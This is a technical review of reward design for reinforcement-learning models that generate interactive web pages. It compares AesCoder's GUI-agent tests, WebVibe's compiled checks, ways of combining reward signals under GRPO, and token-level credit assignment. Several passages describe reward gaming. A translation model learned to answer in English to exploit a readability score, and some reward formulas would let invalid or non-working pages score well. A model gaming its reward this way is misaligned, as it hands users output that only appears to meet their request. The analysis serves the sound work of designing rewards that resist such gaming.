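Developers run interactive tests in two main ways. One is to have a GUI agent look at the page, decide what to try and judge the result. This needs no preparation, but the agent is slow and sometimes clicks the wrong thing. The other is to run a script that works through a fixed list of actions and compares each result with the expected one. The script is fast and consistent, but somebody has to specify in advance what the page should contain.

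### AesCoder's agent

Xiao and colleagues built their GPT-4o agent on WebVoyager, a framework for operating websites with a vision-language model. The agent opens the page in a headless browser while GPT-5 scores the screenshot.

GPT-4o receives the user's request, the page's category and a screenshot with a number next to every element it can use. It first lists and ranks the interactions that matter most for the request, leaving out any that need an internet connection, such as logging in through a social network. During training, it tries at most three of them. It can click an element, type into a text box or wait for a second, and in games it can also press the arrow keys. After each action, it gets a new screenshot and compares it with the previous one. An interaction gets 1 if the page responded correctly and 0 if it didn't, and the interactive score is the sum.

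The prompt sets a fairly strict standard for success. Typing into a search box doesn't count until the agent has also pressed the search button and the page has changed. A list that opens gets no point if clicking its items has no effect. If a menu link seems to do nothing because the agent is already on the page it leads to, the agent has to open another page and come back before scoring the link.

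The sum counts working elements rather than measuring the share that work. The ugly restaurant page from the earlier example had nothing to click, so its interactive score was 0, the same as for a page with three broken buttons, even though the user had asked only for a simple page. A rollout with three trivial working buttons would have scored higher, so this score, like VisRL's screenshot rubric, can reward controls the user didn't request.

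### The expense tracker

GPT-5 rated the expense tracker highly from its screenshot, but the agent found a fault by using the page. Although the date picker worked, the "Add Record" button didn't log the expense or change anything on the screen. The page got an interactive score of 1, but its total reward was still a respectable 0.596.

The test found the fault, but the score understates it. Choosing a date and recording an expense are worth one point each, although recording expenses is the whole purpose of the page. The score would have been the same if the button had worked and the date picker had failed. The agent's importance ranking determines which elements it tries, but not how many points each is worth.

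### Checks compiled in advance

WebVibe (Jiang, Xia and colleagues) replaced the agent with an *execution contract*, a list of checks made before the website is written. A language model first plans the site, naming the pages, the links between them and the interactive parts, and giving each control a visible label and an expected result. An ordinary program then confirms that every page can be reached and turns the plan into routes (page addresses) and checks. The model that writes the reference website is given the routes but not the checks, so it can't write code just to satisfy them. During reinforcement learning, a headless browser runs the same checks on every rollout for that prompt.

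To check a link, the browser finds it by its visible label, clicks it, and confirms that the route, heading and content are the expected ones. The Back button then has to return to the starting page. The contract also covers six kinds of interactive part: filters, search fields, tabs, accordions (sections that fold open), carousels and forms. For these, a check *c* that takes the page from state *a* to state *b* has the pass condition

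$$\text{Pass}(c;\, a \to b) = \Delta_{\text{vis}}(a, b) \land \Phi_{\text{sem}}(c;\, a \to b)$$

Here ∧ means "and", so both parts must hold. $\Delta_{\text{vis}}$ is 1 if the text of the main content or the area around the control changes. The browser masks the control itself, so highlighting the button alone isn't enough to pass. $\Phi_{\text{sem}}$ is 1 if the change has the right meaning, with the items that should appear present and the items that should disappear gone.

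One of the team's examples is a search on a page with eight rows. On the reference website, the query leaves three of them. Several things could happen on the policy model's version:

| After the query | Does the page change? | Is it the right change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three matching rows remain | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Only the search field's outline changes | No | No | Fail |
| Three rows remain, but one is wrong | Yes | No | Fail |
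| All the rows disappear | Yes | No | Fail |

A test that checked only for a change would pass the last two pages. The functional score is the share of checks a website passes, so a site that passes 18 of 20 gets 0.9.

The condition catches only the failures that its assertions test for. If the check for a contact form required only a confirmation message, a page that displayed "Sent" and discarded the text would pass.

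### What each kind of test can cover

AesCoder's agent tries three elements, however many the page has. A WebVibe contract covers every link and every interactive part in the plan, so a fault deep in the site still lowers the score. But the contract misses anything outside the plan, and its six kinds of interactive part don't include games or 3D scenes. WebCatalyst and WebUIProof use GUI agents for tasks like these.

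The larger obstacle is writing the plan. Jiang, Xia and colleagues can specify which three rows should remain because they built a reference website for every prompt. AesCoder's training prompts are open requests like "manage my daily spending", which don't determine any rows, labels or routes. Somebody would have to decide what the page should contain before a contract had anything definite to check.

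In *WebGen-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns the user's request into written instructions for a GUI agent, with the aim of checking every requirement. The team inspected a sample of these instructions and found that 98.3% covered the requirements well. The agent can still find a button whatever the policy model named it, but it no longer decides what to test.

A fixed list also helps because GRPO compares pages with each other. AesCoder's agent makes a new plan for each page, so it may test two rollouts for the same prompt differently. For example, two identical expense trackers might each have a dead "Add Record" button and several working controls. If the agent includes the dead button among its three choices on the first page but overlooks it on the second, the pages score 2 and 3, and training favours the second. Ranking by importance makes this less likely,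 and a fixed list prevents it.

AesCoder's own results suggest that the agent isn't very repeatable. In the repeated OpenDesign runs that gave such stable design scores, the models' average interactive scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.91, with standard deviations of 0.15 to 0.20 across runs. If a page can score at most 3, as in training, independent errors on 840 pages would give the average a standard deviation of at most about 0.05, so something seems to have moved whole runs up or down together. Such a shift would do no harm within a GRPO group if it affected all eight pages equally, but it might not.

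### When the agent makes the mistake

If GPT-4o clicks the wrong element, the page doesn't respond as expected and scores 0, just as it would if its button were broken. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that confusing elements or irrelevant text can mislead the agent, making some scores too low.

Even a fairly good agent makes the comparison between pages unreliable. For example, an agent might operate a working control correctly 80% of the time and never give credit to a broken one. Suppose it tests three controls on each of two pages, and all three work on the first page but only two work on the second. The first page scores higher 65% of the time, the two tie 28% of the time, and the second page scores higher 7% of the time.

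Xiao and colleagues argue that the agent's failures are partly informative, because they reveal non-standard or poor design. A button that GPT-4o can't identify may have a vague label that would confuse people too, so it is useful for the policy model to learn to label buttons clearly. But GPT-4o also fails for reasons that wouldn't affect a human visitor. For example, the test adds numbers to its screenshots, and the prompt includes a warning not to confuse them with other numbers on the page, such as the days in a calendar. A page with a date picker may therefore lose points because of a problem that the test introduced.

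The agent's action list has a similar effect. It doesn't include dragging, so a planning board with cards that users drag between columns can't get credit for its main feature. This error doesn't cancel out over many groups as a random one would, and the policy model would learn to avoid dragging.

The team's other defence is the limit of three elements, together with the instruction to start with the most important ones. Short tests help because errors accumulate. *InterWebCoder* (Xiao, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a separate project from AesCoder, used an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna to test pages during training. The tasks averaged 16 steps, and the agent's success rate was 65.8%. If every step must succeed, this corresponds to a success rate of about 97.4% per step, at which the same agent would complete a three-step task 92% of the time. Xiao, Dai and colleagues treat their result as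 evidence that GUI agents are unreliable, but some of the failures may have been caused by real faults in the pages.

However, limiting the agent to three clicks doesn't make any single click more reliable. One mistake removes a third of the maximum score, and it affects an important feature because the agent chooses the most important elements to test. I expect the limit to reduce the noise but not remove it.

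Another remedy is to record what went wrong. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes WebCatalyst, a system that trains a model mainly on small browser games and logs which element each click actually hit. A judge then labels each failure as a missed click, a valid action that the page ignored, an illegal move that the page correctly refused, or a timing error. A missed click mainly lowers the step's score for correct execution, which is worth 25 points out of 100. The page still loses points for the agent's mistake, but fewer than it would lose for a button that didn't work.

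Hu and colleagues point out that slow rendering and delayed updates make a graphical interface less predictable than a text-based one. The model's own delay can also affect the test. In a Snake game, the snake may hit the wall before the model chooses a key, so Wang and colleagues pause the browser's clock while the model generates its next action.

With such precautions, an agent's scores can match people's fairly well. Wang and colleagues had researchers use and rate more than 70 pages without knowing which model had made each one. Their ratings correlated at 0.81 with scores from GPT-5.6 Terra, the judge in the main experiments, but at only 0.61 with scores from Qwen3.6-27B, a weaker judge. As in the OpenDesign comparison, though, the pages came from models of very different ability. AesCoder's agent ran on GPT-4o, a much older model, so its scores were probably less accurate.

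### When the script makes the mistake

Compiled checks can also fail a page unfairly. In the search example, the policy model's page failed because the browser couldn't find a search field with the expected label. The query never ran, so all eight rows stayed. The field might have worked under another label. The failure is still partly fair, because in WebVibe the policy model receives screenshots of the website it has to rebuild and can read most labels there.

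InterWebCoder's test scripts find each page element by its *test ID*, a hidden label in the code such as "follow-button-salesforce". The policy model gets screenshots of the page before and after each action, but not the list of IDs, so it has to learn the naming style from examples. A good part of an early score therefore measures whether the model has named elements correctly rather than whether the page works. Before training, 97.5% of the base model's pages were complete and ran, but they contained only 6.89% of the required IDs and passed 0.75% of the test steps. After fine-tuning on 200 examples, the pages contained 85.80% of the IDs and passed 14.10% of the steps.

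Later training also improved function. In IWR-Bench, models rebuild interactive pages from recordings, and an agent finds the elements from ordinary descriptions, without test IDs. The fine-tuned model completed 15.77% of the actions, and reinforcement learning with the scripts raised this to 46.38%.

Writing a correct script is also difficult. Xiao, Dai and colleagues had models generate a page and a matching script for each of 249 tasks. Without repairs or extra information about the code, only 39 pairs passed. Using a set of rules, the researchers attributed 67 of the 210 failures to the page and 44 to the script, but couldn't determine the cause of the other 99. Their full method shows the script writer the relevant code, determines whether the page or the script is at fault and repairs it, which reduced the failures to 26. Scripts still have an advantage over a GUI agent because developers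 can find and fix script mistakes before training begins, whereas an agent can make a new mistake on every rollout.

### The cost of testing every rollout

Reinforcement learning for AesCoder took a week on eight MI300 GPUs. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter model took about two days on the same hardware, even though it made three passes through 358,000 examples and reinforcement learning had only 20,000 prompts. Xiao and colleagues don't report how much of the week was spent on testing pages rather than writing them and updating the model. But testing a page with three elements to try requires at least four replies from GPT-4o, so a full step of 512 pages can require more than 2,000 replies.

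InterWebCoder provides the breakdown. Xiao, Dai and colleagues trained the same 9-billion-parameter base model with their own method and with the methods of WebGen-Agent and WebGen-R1, and measured the time per sample:

| Method | Source of the reward | Time for the reward | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGen-Agent | Screenshots and a GUI agent | 130.0 s | 392.0 s |
| WebGen-R1 | Running the site and an LLM judge | 92.4 s | 367.3 s |
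| InterWebCoder | Test script and image similarity | 2.1 s | 281.2 s |

The scripts cut the time needed to compute the reward by more than 97%, but training became only 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, because writing the pages and updating the model take most of the time. WebGen-R1 has no GUI agent and still takes 92 seconds, so dropping the agent alone removes less than a third of the delay.

Scripts move some of the cost of testing to the preparation stage. Generating and repairing a page with its script cost about six US cents in model fees, and the script can then test any number of rollouts. Wang and colleagues paid about 34 cents for each rollout their agent tested, or roughly $1,075 over 40 training steps.

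### Acting and judging at the same time

WebCatalyst reduces the delay by splitting the work between two roles. An execution agent chooses and performs the actions, up to eight per page. A separate judge compares the screenshots before and after each action and scores the step. The agent doesn't have to wait for each score, so the two delays don't add up.

As soon as the agent completes an action, the system queues the screenshots and a record of the action. The agent moves on to its next action while the judge scores the queued ones. When the agent has finished, the system waits for the remaining scores, and a final judge combines all the scores into one for the whole page.

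If the agent takes 10 seconds to choose and perform an action and the judge takes another 10 to score it, eight steps take 160 seconds in sequence. With the queue, the agent finishes after 80 seconds and the judge 10 seconds later, so the test takes 90 seconds plus the final judgement. The agent doesn't have to wait for the judge because it chooses its next action from the screen and its own history, without seeing the scores. AesCoder's agent would need changes to use such a queue, because GPT-4o scores the last interaction and chooses the next action in the same reply. This saves a call at each step, but the next action has to wait for the scoring.

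Even with the queue, testing the 80 rollouts in each WebCatalyst training step took about 40 minutes. Much of this was due to a limit of 50 requests per minute on the judging model. A page that uses all eight turns needs eight calls for the agent, eight for the judge and one for the final score. Eighty such pages need 1,360 calls, which take at least 27 minutes at that limit, however many run in parallel.

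Wang and colleagues also suggest, as future work, running the tests while the policy model writes the next rollouts. The model would then learn from pages written by a version of itself about one step older.

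## Combining the signals into one reward

The formula that combines the execution check, the design score and the interactive test into one reward determines how far a high score on one can offset a low score on another. For example, it determines whether a better-looking page can make up for a broken button and, if so, how much better it must look.

### AesCoder's weighted sum

Xiao and colleagues add the three signals with fixed weights:

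$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{exec}} + 0.8\,r_{\text{static}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{interact}}$$

Here $r_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 for a page that passes the syntax check. The other two terms are GPT-5's screenshot score and the number of successful interactions, each converted to a scale that starts at −1. The team's published failure cases show the formula at work:

| Page | Execution | Screenshot | Interaction | Reward |
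|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal website with a repeated id | Fails | Not scored | Not tested | −1 |
| Ugly restaurant page | 0.1 × 1 | 0.8 × −0.64 | 0.1 × −1 | −0.512 |
| Expense tracker with a dead button | 0.1 × 1 | 0.8 × 0.62 | 0.1 × 0 | 0.596 |

The restaurant page's screenshot scored 18 and the expense tracker's scored 81, so the conversion must be (*s* − 50)/50, where *s* is the screenshot score. On the interaction scale, no successes count as −1 and one success as 0, but Xiao and colleagues don't state the values for two or three. If every further success added 1, a perfect page would get a combined reward of 1.1. If the scale stopped at 1, a third success might add nothing.

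### Why invalid pages need their own rule

An invalid page is assigned −1 directly, rather than the sum of its available scores. Such a page has no screenshot or interaction score, so only the execution term would remain, and the reward would be 0.1 × −1 = −0.1. That is higher than the reward for any valid page with no working interaction and fewer than 43.75 screenshot points, such as the ugly restaurant page at −0.512. On a difficult prompt, the policy model could then raise its reward by producing invalid HTML.

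Giving every invalid page a reward of −1 closes this loophole. The worst possible valid page gets 0.1 − 0.8 − 0.1 = −0.8, so any valid page scores higher than any invalid one.

The rule also means that the execution weight has very little effect. Every page that reaches the sum has passed the check, so they all get the same 0.1. This puts valid pages slightly further above the rejected ones, but it can't change the order of the valid pages. In a group with no rejected pages, the 0.1 cancels out because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward.

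### When the dead page wins

Suppose the policy model writes four pages for one prompt. Page A is invalid. Page B looks excellent, but nothing on it works. Page C looks a little plainer and has one working control. Page D is as ugly as the restaurant page and has no working controls. The table shows their rewards and advantages with AesCoder's weights, and with weights that favour interaction (0.1 for execution, 0.5 for the screenshot and 0.4 for interaction):

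| Page | Screenshot score | Successes | Reward, AesCoder's weights | Advantage | Reward, other weights | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | – | −1 | −1.32 | −1 | −1.29 |
| B | 90 | 0 | 0.64 | +1.01 | 0.10 | +0.68 |
| C | 80 | 1 | 0.58 | +0.93 | 0.40 | +1.22 |
| D | 18 | 0 | −0.512 | −0.62 | −0.62 | −0.61 |

With AesCoder's weights, the nonworking page B scores higher than the partly working page C. Each screenshot point adds 0.8/50 = 0.016 to the reward, and the first successful interaction adds 0.1, equivalent to 6.25 screenshot points. Page C's successful interaction therefore doesn't make up for page B's lead of 10 screenshot points.

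Noise in the judge's scores can easily hide an advantage of 6.25 points. If GPT-5's error on a single page had a standard deviation of 5 points, the scores of two equally good pages would differ by more than 6.25 points over a third of the time.

With the other weights, a screenshot point is worth 0.01 and the first success 0.4, or 40 points, so page C wins clearly. But the GUI agent's mistakes also do more damage. If it misses the one working button on a page, the page loses the equivalent of 40 screenshot points instead of 6.25. AesCoder's low weight therefore limits the damage from an unreliable test, whether or not the team chose it for this reason. Xiao and colleagues also trained models with other weights, which shifted the balance between looks and function.

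VisRL also uses a weighted sum and adds a penalty term. Tsai and colleagues measure interaction as a success rate rather than a count, but a high visual score can still make up for controls that don't work.

### Weight times spread

GRPO responds only to differences within a group, so each signal's effect on training depends on its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its values in that group.

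Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove a version of this for summed rewards. When the signals are uncorrelated, the correlation between signal *k* and the advantage is

$$\frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma}$$

where $w_k$ is the signal's weight, $\sigma_k$ its spread and $\sigma$ the spread of the total reward. (Their own formula has no separate weights, but multiplying a reward by a weight multiplies its spread by the same amount.)

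Suppose four of eight valid AesCoder pages have one successful interaction each and the other four have none. If the pages' screenshot scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, the screenshot term has a standard deviation of 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the interaction term has one of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The screenshot term then has only 1.6 times the influence of the interaction term, although its weight is 8 times as large. If the screenshot scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, it would have 6.4 times the influence. If the agent recorded one success on all eight pages, the interaction term would have no influence, whatever its weight.

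A signal with a large spread can dominate training. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, to translate English into readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score. The readability score penalised difficult Japanese words, and the model learned to avoid them all by answering in English. One such answer scored 0.99 for readability. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Chinese, the share of answers in the wrong language rose from 14.7% before training to 68.7% after.

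Normalising the two rewards separately reduced the share to 5.6%. Keeping the plain sum but penalising answers in the wrong language reduced it to 1.2%, so repairing the faulty reward worked better than rebalancing the two. Using both methods reduced it to 0.6%.

### Normalising each signal separately

Separate normalisation changes the order of the calculation. Instead of adding the rewards and then comparing the totals within the group, training compares the rollouts on each signal first and then adds the results:

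$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_i^{(k)} - \text{mean}(r^{(k)})}{\text{std}(r^{(k)})}$$

Here $r_i^{(k)}$ is the score of rollout *i* on signal *k*. Each signal that varies within the group now has a spread of 1 before weighting, whatever its original scale. A signal that is the same for every rollout contributes nothing.

Several teams developed this method at about the same time. Ichihara and colleagues gave every signal the same weight. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) introduced the same step for a model that classifies images, because its rewards had different ranges and levelled off at different times. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, added weights and a second normalisation across the whole training batch, which keeps the advantages from growing as developers add more rewards.

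Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA illustrate the problem with groups of two rollouts, each scored on two pass-or-fail rewards. In one group, the first rollout earns neither reward and the second earns one. In another group, the first again earns neither, but the second earns both. GRPO gives the two groups identical advantages because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap between the rollouts' total rewards. Normalising each reward separately gives the rollout that earns both rewards twice the advantage of the rollout that earns one.

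The method doesn't break every tie. Suppose two pages look good but don't work, and a third works but looks bad. With pass-or-fail rewards, each page's total is 1, so GRPO gets no training signal. Liu, Dong and colleagues say their method can distinguish between outputs with these rewards. Each signal produces non-zero advantages on its own, but with equal weights they cancel exactly when added. For the working page to score highest, a developer has to give function a higher weight, and then the plain sum would also separate the pages.

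The experiments mostly favour separate normalisation. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the required format. Over five runs, accuracy averaged 32.81% with separate normalisation and 30.18% with the plain sum, and the share of correctly formatted answers averaged 80.66% and 76.33%, respectively.

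They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write programs, rewarding it for passing tests, keeping correct answers short and avoiding errors. With separate normalisation, fewer answers were too long and fewer programs crashed or failed to compile. On APPS, for example, the share of programs with these errors fell from 20.3% to 18.8%. Test pass rates with and without separate normalisation were within 0.7 percentage points of each other on all four benchmarks.

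Gao and colleagues provide the evidence closest to web pages. AesCode has a visual checklist score and six calculated rewards for things such as required text, chart data and whether the content fits on the canvas. Training normalises each reward separately and averages those that apply, so a poster without a chart doesn't lose points for lacking chart data. The visual score on their benchmark was 75.80 with this method and 70.68 with GRPO on the summed rewards, while the score for content and technical correctness was nearly the same (90.07 and 90.32).

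The gain is large, but Gao and colleagues' explanation for it is incomplete. They argue that a calculated reward that is close to its maximum on most pages can outweigh the visual reward when the two are summed. A high score alone can't do this, because GRPO subtracts the average reward of each group of pages. The calculated rewards would also have to vary more within groups than the visual reward did.

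Separate normalisation can give a nearly perfect reward more influence. Suppose seven of eight pages score 1.00 for correct text and the eighth scores 0.98. In a plain sum, this difference of 0.02 would barely affect the total. After separate normalisation, the eighth page gets −2.65 on that signal, the same as if it had scored 0.

### An exchange rate that moves

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that normalising each signal separately in effect divides its weight by the signal's spread on each prompt. A one-unit difference therefore counts for more when the signal varies less.

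For AesCoder this would make the exchange rate between looks and function change from prompt to prompt. The table below assumes that half of the pages in a group have one successful interaction and the other half have none. It shows how many screenshot points the success would be worth:

| Standard deviation of screenshot scores | Plain sum, AesCoder's weights | Separate normalisation, AesCoder's weights | Separate normalisation, equal weights |
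|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 6.25 | 1.25 | 10 |
| 10 points | 6.25 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 25 points | 6.25 | 6.25 | 50 |

If Xiao and colleagues had normalised the rewards separately and kept their weights, a working button would have counted for *less* in most groups, unless the pages differed greatly in appearance. When the pages look almost equally good, separate normalisation also magnifies the small differences between their screenshot scores, much of which may be GPT-5's random error. Equal weights would stop the button from counting for less, but the small screenshot differences would still be magnified.

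Developers can also correct the scales without normalising every group separately. Ichihara and colleagues measured the mean and spread of each translation reward on older data and kept those values fixed throughout training. The results were almost as good, and the model didn't exploit the readability score. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within each group. However, the spread differs between kinds of text, and probably between kinds of web page, so values measured on restaurant sites may not suit games.

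### WebVibe's gated average

WebVibe multiplies an average by its render gate:

$$R = g\,(0.5\,F + 0.5\,V)$$

Here *g* is 1 for a page that passes the gate and 0 otherwise, *F* is the share of functional checks passed, and *V* is the average similarity to the reference screenshots. Both *F* and *V* run from 0 to 1.

In WebVibe, as in AesCoder, good looks can't make up for a page that doesn't open. They can still make up for broken controls, but broken controls can lower the reward more than in AesCoder. On a WebVibe site with 20 checks, each check is worth 0.025, the same as 5 points of visual similarity on a 100-point scale. The equivalent in AesCoder is 6.25 points, but AesCoder tries only three interactions, while WebVibe counts all 20 checks. A WebVibe site that fails every check can get at most half of the maximum reward. An AesCoder page with no working controls can get up to 0.8, which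 is more than the page with one working control and 80 screenshot points gets.

In practice, a WebVibe site that doesn't work gets much less than half the reward, because Jiang, Xia and colleagues also give states that can't be reached a similarity of zero. Suppose the site has 20 checks and 10 reference screenshots, and one link fails. If the linked page would have had a similarity of 0.9, the reward falls by 0.025 for the failed check and by another 0.045 for the missing screenshot.

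The same formula would reverse the result of the four-page example. If *F* were the share of three tested controls that worked and *V* the screenshot score divided by 100, page B, where none worked, would get 0.45 and the partly working page C about 0.57. The first working control would raise the reward as much as 33 more screenshot points. AesCoder has no reference website to supply WebVibe's checks and screenshots, but it could combine its own scores this way.

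### Signals that overlap

The broken link counts twice because WebVibe's two signals partly measure the same thing. Olaleye and colleagues study the general problem. When signals rise and fall together, adding them counts their shared part once for each signal, so the weights understate how much it matters.

Whether counting the same feature more than once is a fault depends on the purpose. A broken link keeps the visitor from reaching a whole page, so a double penalty seems fair. But if a developer adds three visual scores that all respond to color gradients, those gradients may have three times the intended influence.

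Olaleye and colleagues tried to remove the overlap by *whitening* the signals, which makes them uncorrelated, before adding them. On tool calling with three rewards, their method's average reward during training was 3.8% higher than that of Liu, Dong and colleagues' method, but its accuracy on new tasks was slightly lower. Olaleye and colleagues also normalised across the batch instead of within each group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of whitening.

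Whitening can also turn a reward into a penalty. With two signals of weights *a* and *b*, where *a* is larger, this happens to the signal with the smaller weight when the correlation exceeds

$$\frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

In one experiment on mathematics problems, the two rewards were almost identical. Whitening made the reward with the smaller weight count negatively, and the score for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13. With AesCoder's weights of 0.8 and 0.1, this would happen once the correlation between the two rewards rose above 0.25. If good-looking pages also tended to work better, whitening could train the model to make fewer controls work.

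### Making looks depend on function

A stricter option is to prevent a good design score from compensating at all for a page that doesn't work. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) compares ways to combine signals for programs that should be both correct and fast. Suppose correctness and speed are each scored as −1 or 1. An average with equal weights gives 0 to both a fast but wrong program and a correct but slow one. A reward with two gates gives any wrong program −1, a correct but slow one 0, and a correct and fast one 1.

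For a web page, the equivalent would be to count the screenshot score only if the main control works. Page B in the four-page example would then lose its 90 points.

Liu, Dong and colleagues found that giving one reward only when another goal is met can succeed where changing the weights fails. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems within a length limit. Keeping answers short was much easier than getting them right, and the model learned it first. Reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit on AIME, a set of competition problems. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers, so a short but wrong answer no longer earned it. With the rewards normalised separately, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

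Too few rollouts may meet the condition, so *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models with reinforcement learning, recommends a gradual gate. The gate multiplies the points for good behaviour by $f\,\sigma(f)$, where $f$ is the correctness score from 0 to 1 and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function $1/(1+e^{-f})$. A completely wrong answer gets none of the points. A half-correct answer gets about 43% of what a fully correct one gets, so the model can still learn from partly correct answers. But if nearly every answer is completely wrong, even this gate leaves little to learn from.

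AesCoder could easily have this problem. Its trained models averaged less than one successful interaction per page in the repeated tests on OpenDesign, so many pages probably had none. A strict gate on function would have removed the design signal from all of those pages, including the ones where GPT-4o had just clicked the wrong element.

The gate would also penalise pages that don't need controls, such as a well-designed version of the simple restaurant page. Applying it fairly would require specifying in advance what should work on each page, as WebVibe's contract does.

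## Assigning the reward to parts of the code

Even if developers combine the signals carefully, every token in a rollout still gets the same advantage. If a page has a working menu and a broken contact form, training therefore reinforces or discourages the code for both together.

The model can still learn to write working forms, because pages with them score higher on average than similar pages with broken ones. But it learns slowly, because everything else on the page also affects the reward. In WebCatalyst, Wang and colleagues trained on pages that started at about 33 kilobytes of code on average. The code behind one form might be less than one kilobyte of that.

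*Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which parts of an output earned the reward. Several teams have tried to solve it by using test results to decide how much weight each token gets in training.

### Finding the first wrong step

RLTF could penalise a single line if the program crashed there, but a program with faulty logic often runs to the end. Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, locate such faults in Python programs by comparing each program with a correct one. In one example, a program should find the length of the longest strictly increasing sequence in a list, skipping numbers where necessary. For the list 1, 3, 3, 5 the answer is 3, but the program returns 4 because it uses "≥" instead of ">".

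The method runs both programs on the failed test and records the values of their variables. A language model then finds the first point where the records differ, which here is the comparison of the two 3s. The method assigns the full advantage to the tokens at that point and none to the rest of the program.

A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 82.1% of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, compared with 79.0% when every token shared the advantage. Giving the whole advantage to a random part of the program that had run led to 79.6%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right part. The 2.5-point difference between choosing the right part and a random one is only about four problems, but choosing the right part also scored higher on a second benchmark, at 68.9% compared with 67.1%.

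The method needs a correct program with a similar structure, which an open request for a web page doesn't supply.

### Crediting the code that ran

*Action-Trace Credit*, part of WebCatalyst, needs no reference program. When the GUI agent clicks, presses keys or moves the mouse, Chrome's debugging tools record which of the page's JavaScript functions run and how they call one another. If the judge decides the action succeeded, the system finds the tokens in those functions.

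Each recorded function has a depth *d*. The innermost running function has depth 0, the function that called it has depth 1, and so on. A token recorded at several depths keeps the smallest. Its weight is then

$$w = 1 + \beta\,\text{sgn}(A)\,\gamma^{d}$$

where *A* is the page's advantage and sgn(*A*) is +1 or −1, depending on whether the advantage is positive or negative. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5 and $\gamma$ to 0.9. Tokens outside the recorded functions have a weight of 1. Training multiplies the advantage by each token's weight and divides by the average weight on the page, so the average advantage stays at *A*.

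Suppose the page with the broken form has 1,000 tokens. Clicking the menu runs a handler of 100 tokens, which calls another 100-token function to open the menu. The tokens then get these advantages:

| Code | Depth | Page's advantage is +1 | Page's advantage is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function that opens the menu | 0 | +1.37 | −0.55 |
| Handler that calls it | 1 | +1.32 | −0.61 |
| Everything else, including the form | – | +0.91 | −1.10 |

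On a good page, training still reinforces the broken form, but less than it reinforces the menu. On a bad page, it discourages the menu only about half as much as the form. If the same code appeared once on each page, the two updates would add up to +0.82 for the function that opens the menu and −0.19 for the form. Under plain GRPO, both totals would be zero.

The depth makes little difference with these settings. A function five calls further out still gets 59% of the innermost function's bonus.

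Wang and colleagues use only successful actions because a failure is harder to trace to its cause. The code that ran may be correct while the faulty or missing part is elsewhere. Ignoring failures also avoids penalizing whatever code happened to run when the agent clicked the wrong element.

Adding Action-Trace Credit raised the trained model's total score on mini-games from 70.3 to 75.3 out of 100. Function improved from 58.2 to 63.2 and appearance from 82.3 to 87.5. Appearance improved as much as function, which is surprising because the method favours only code that runs during successful actions. This is possibly because browser games often draw their graphics with JavaScript, so the recorded functions may also produce much of what the player sees.

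Action-Trace Credit hardly changed accuracy on ordinary web pages (56.8% and 56.9%), but it made training faster. The model reached 56–57% at about step 30 with it and about step 70 without it. The average training reward reached a comparable level in about 1.84 times fewer steps.

The method covers only about 23% of the generated code. It can't record a menu that opens through CSS (which controls a page's appearance) or a date picker built into the browser, because neither runs any of the page's own functions. Such features can work without earning the bonus, so training may favour JavaScript where something simpler would do. The innermost functions grew from 10.57% to 13.20% of the code during training. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of more robust interaction logic, but favouring this code could increase its share without making it more robust.

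### Blaming the code that failed

*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from failures instead. Before training, a language model expands each request and turns it into a fixed list of requirements. During training, Claude Opus 4.8 reads each rollout's code, reports the requirements it doesn't meet, and quotes the code responsible. A script finds the quoted code on the page and adds related code, such as the function around it and other functions that use the same variable.

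The paper's worked example is a request for a poker quiz that shows the player's accuracy. The page counts a question as answered only when the answer is correct, so after the first correct answer it shows 100%, however many wrong answers came before. The judge quotes the lines that update the count, and the script adds to these lines the function that displays the percentage and the code that handles the submit button.

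The weight of each token depends on whether the whole page did better or worse than the group's average:

| Code | Page below average | Page average or better |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted as faulty | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Related to the fault | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The accuracy fault lowers the page's reward only from 1 to 0.904. If the other pages in the group are worse, the page gets a positive advantage and training still reinforces the faulty lines, though slightly less than the rest.

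Discouraging faulty code on every page worked less well than using the weights in the table. On MiniAppBench, a benchmark of small interactive applications, the model trained with this stricter rule passed 37.00% of the tasks, against 41.25% with the weights in the table. Jin and colleagues argue that the stricter rule conflicts with GRPO when GRPO has rated a page better than the alternatives. Another possible reason is that the judge sometimes quotes correct code as faulty, and the stricter rule would then discourage that code even on good pages.

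With the same rewards but no token weights, the model passed 33.00%, so the weights added 8.25 points. Some of this gain may not come from finding the right lines. Jin and colleagues, unlike Wang and colleagues, don't divide by the average weight, so a bad page with a lot of quoted code also influences the update more than other pages do. A run with the same weights on randomly chosen code, like Kumar and colleagues' control, would show how much of the gain depends on location.

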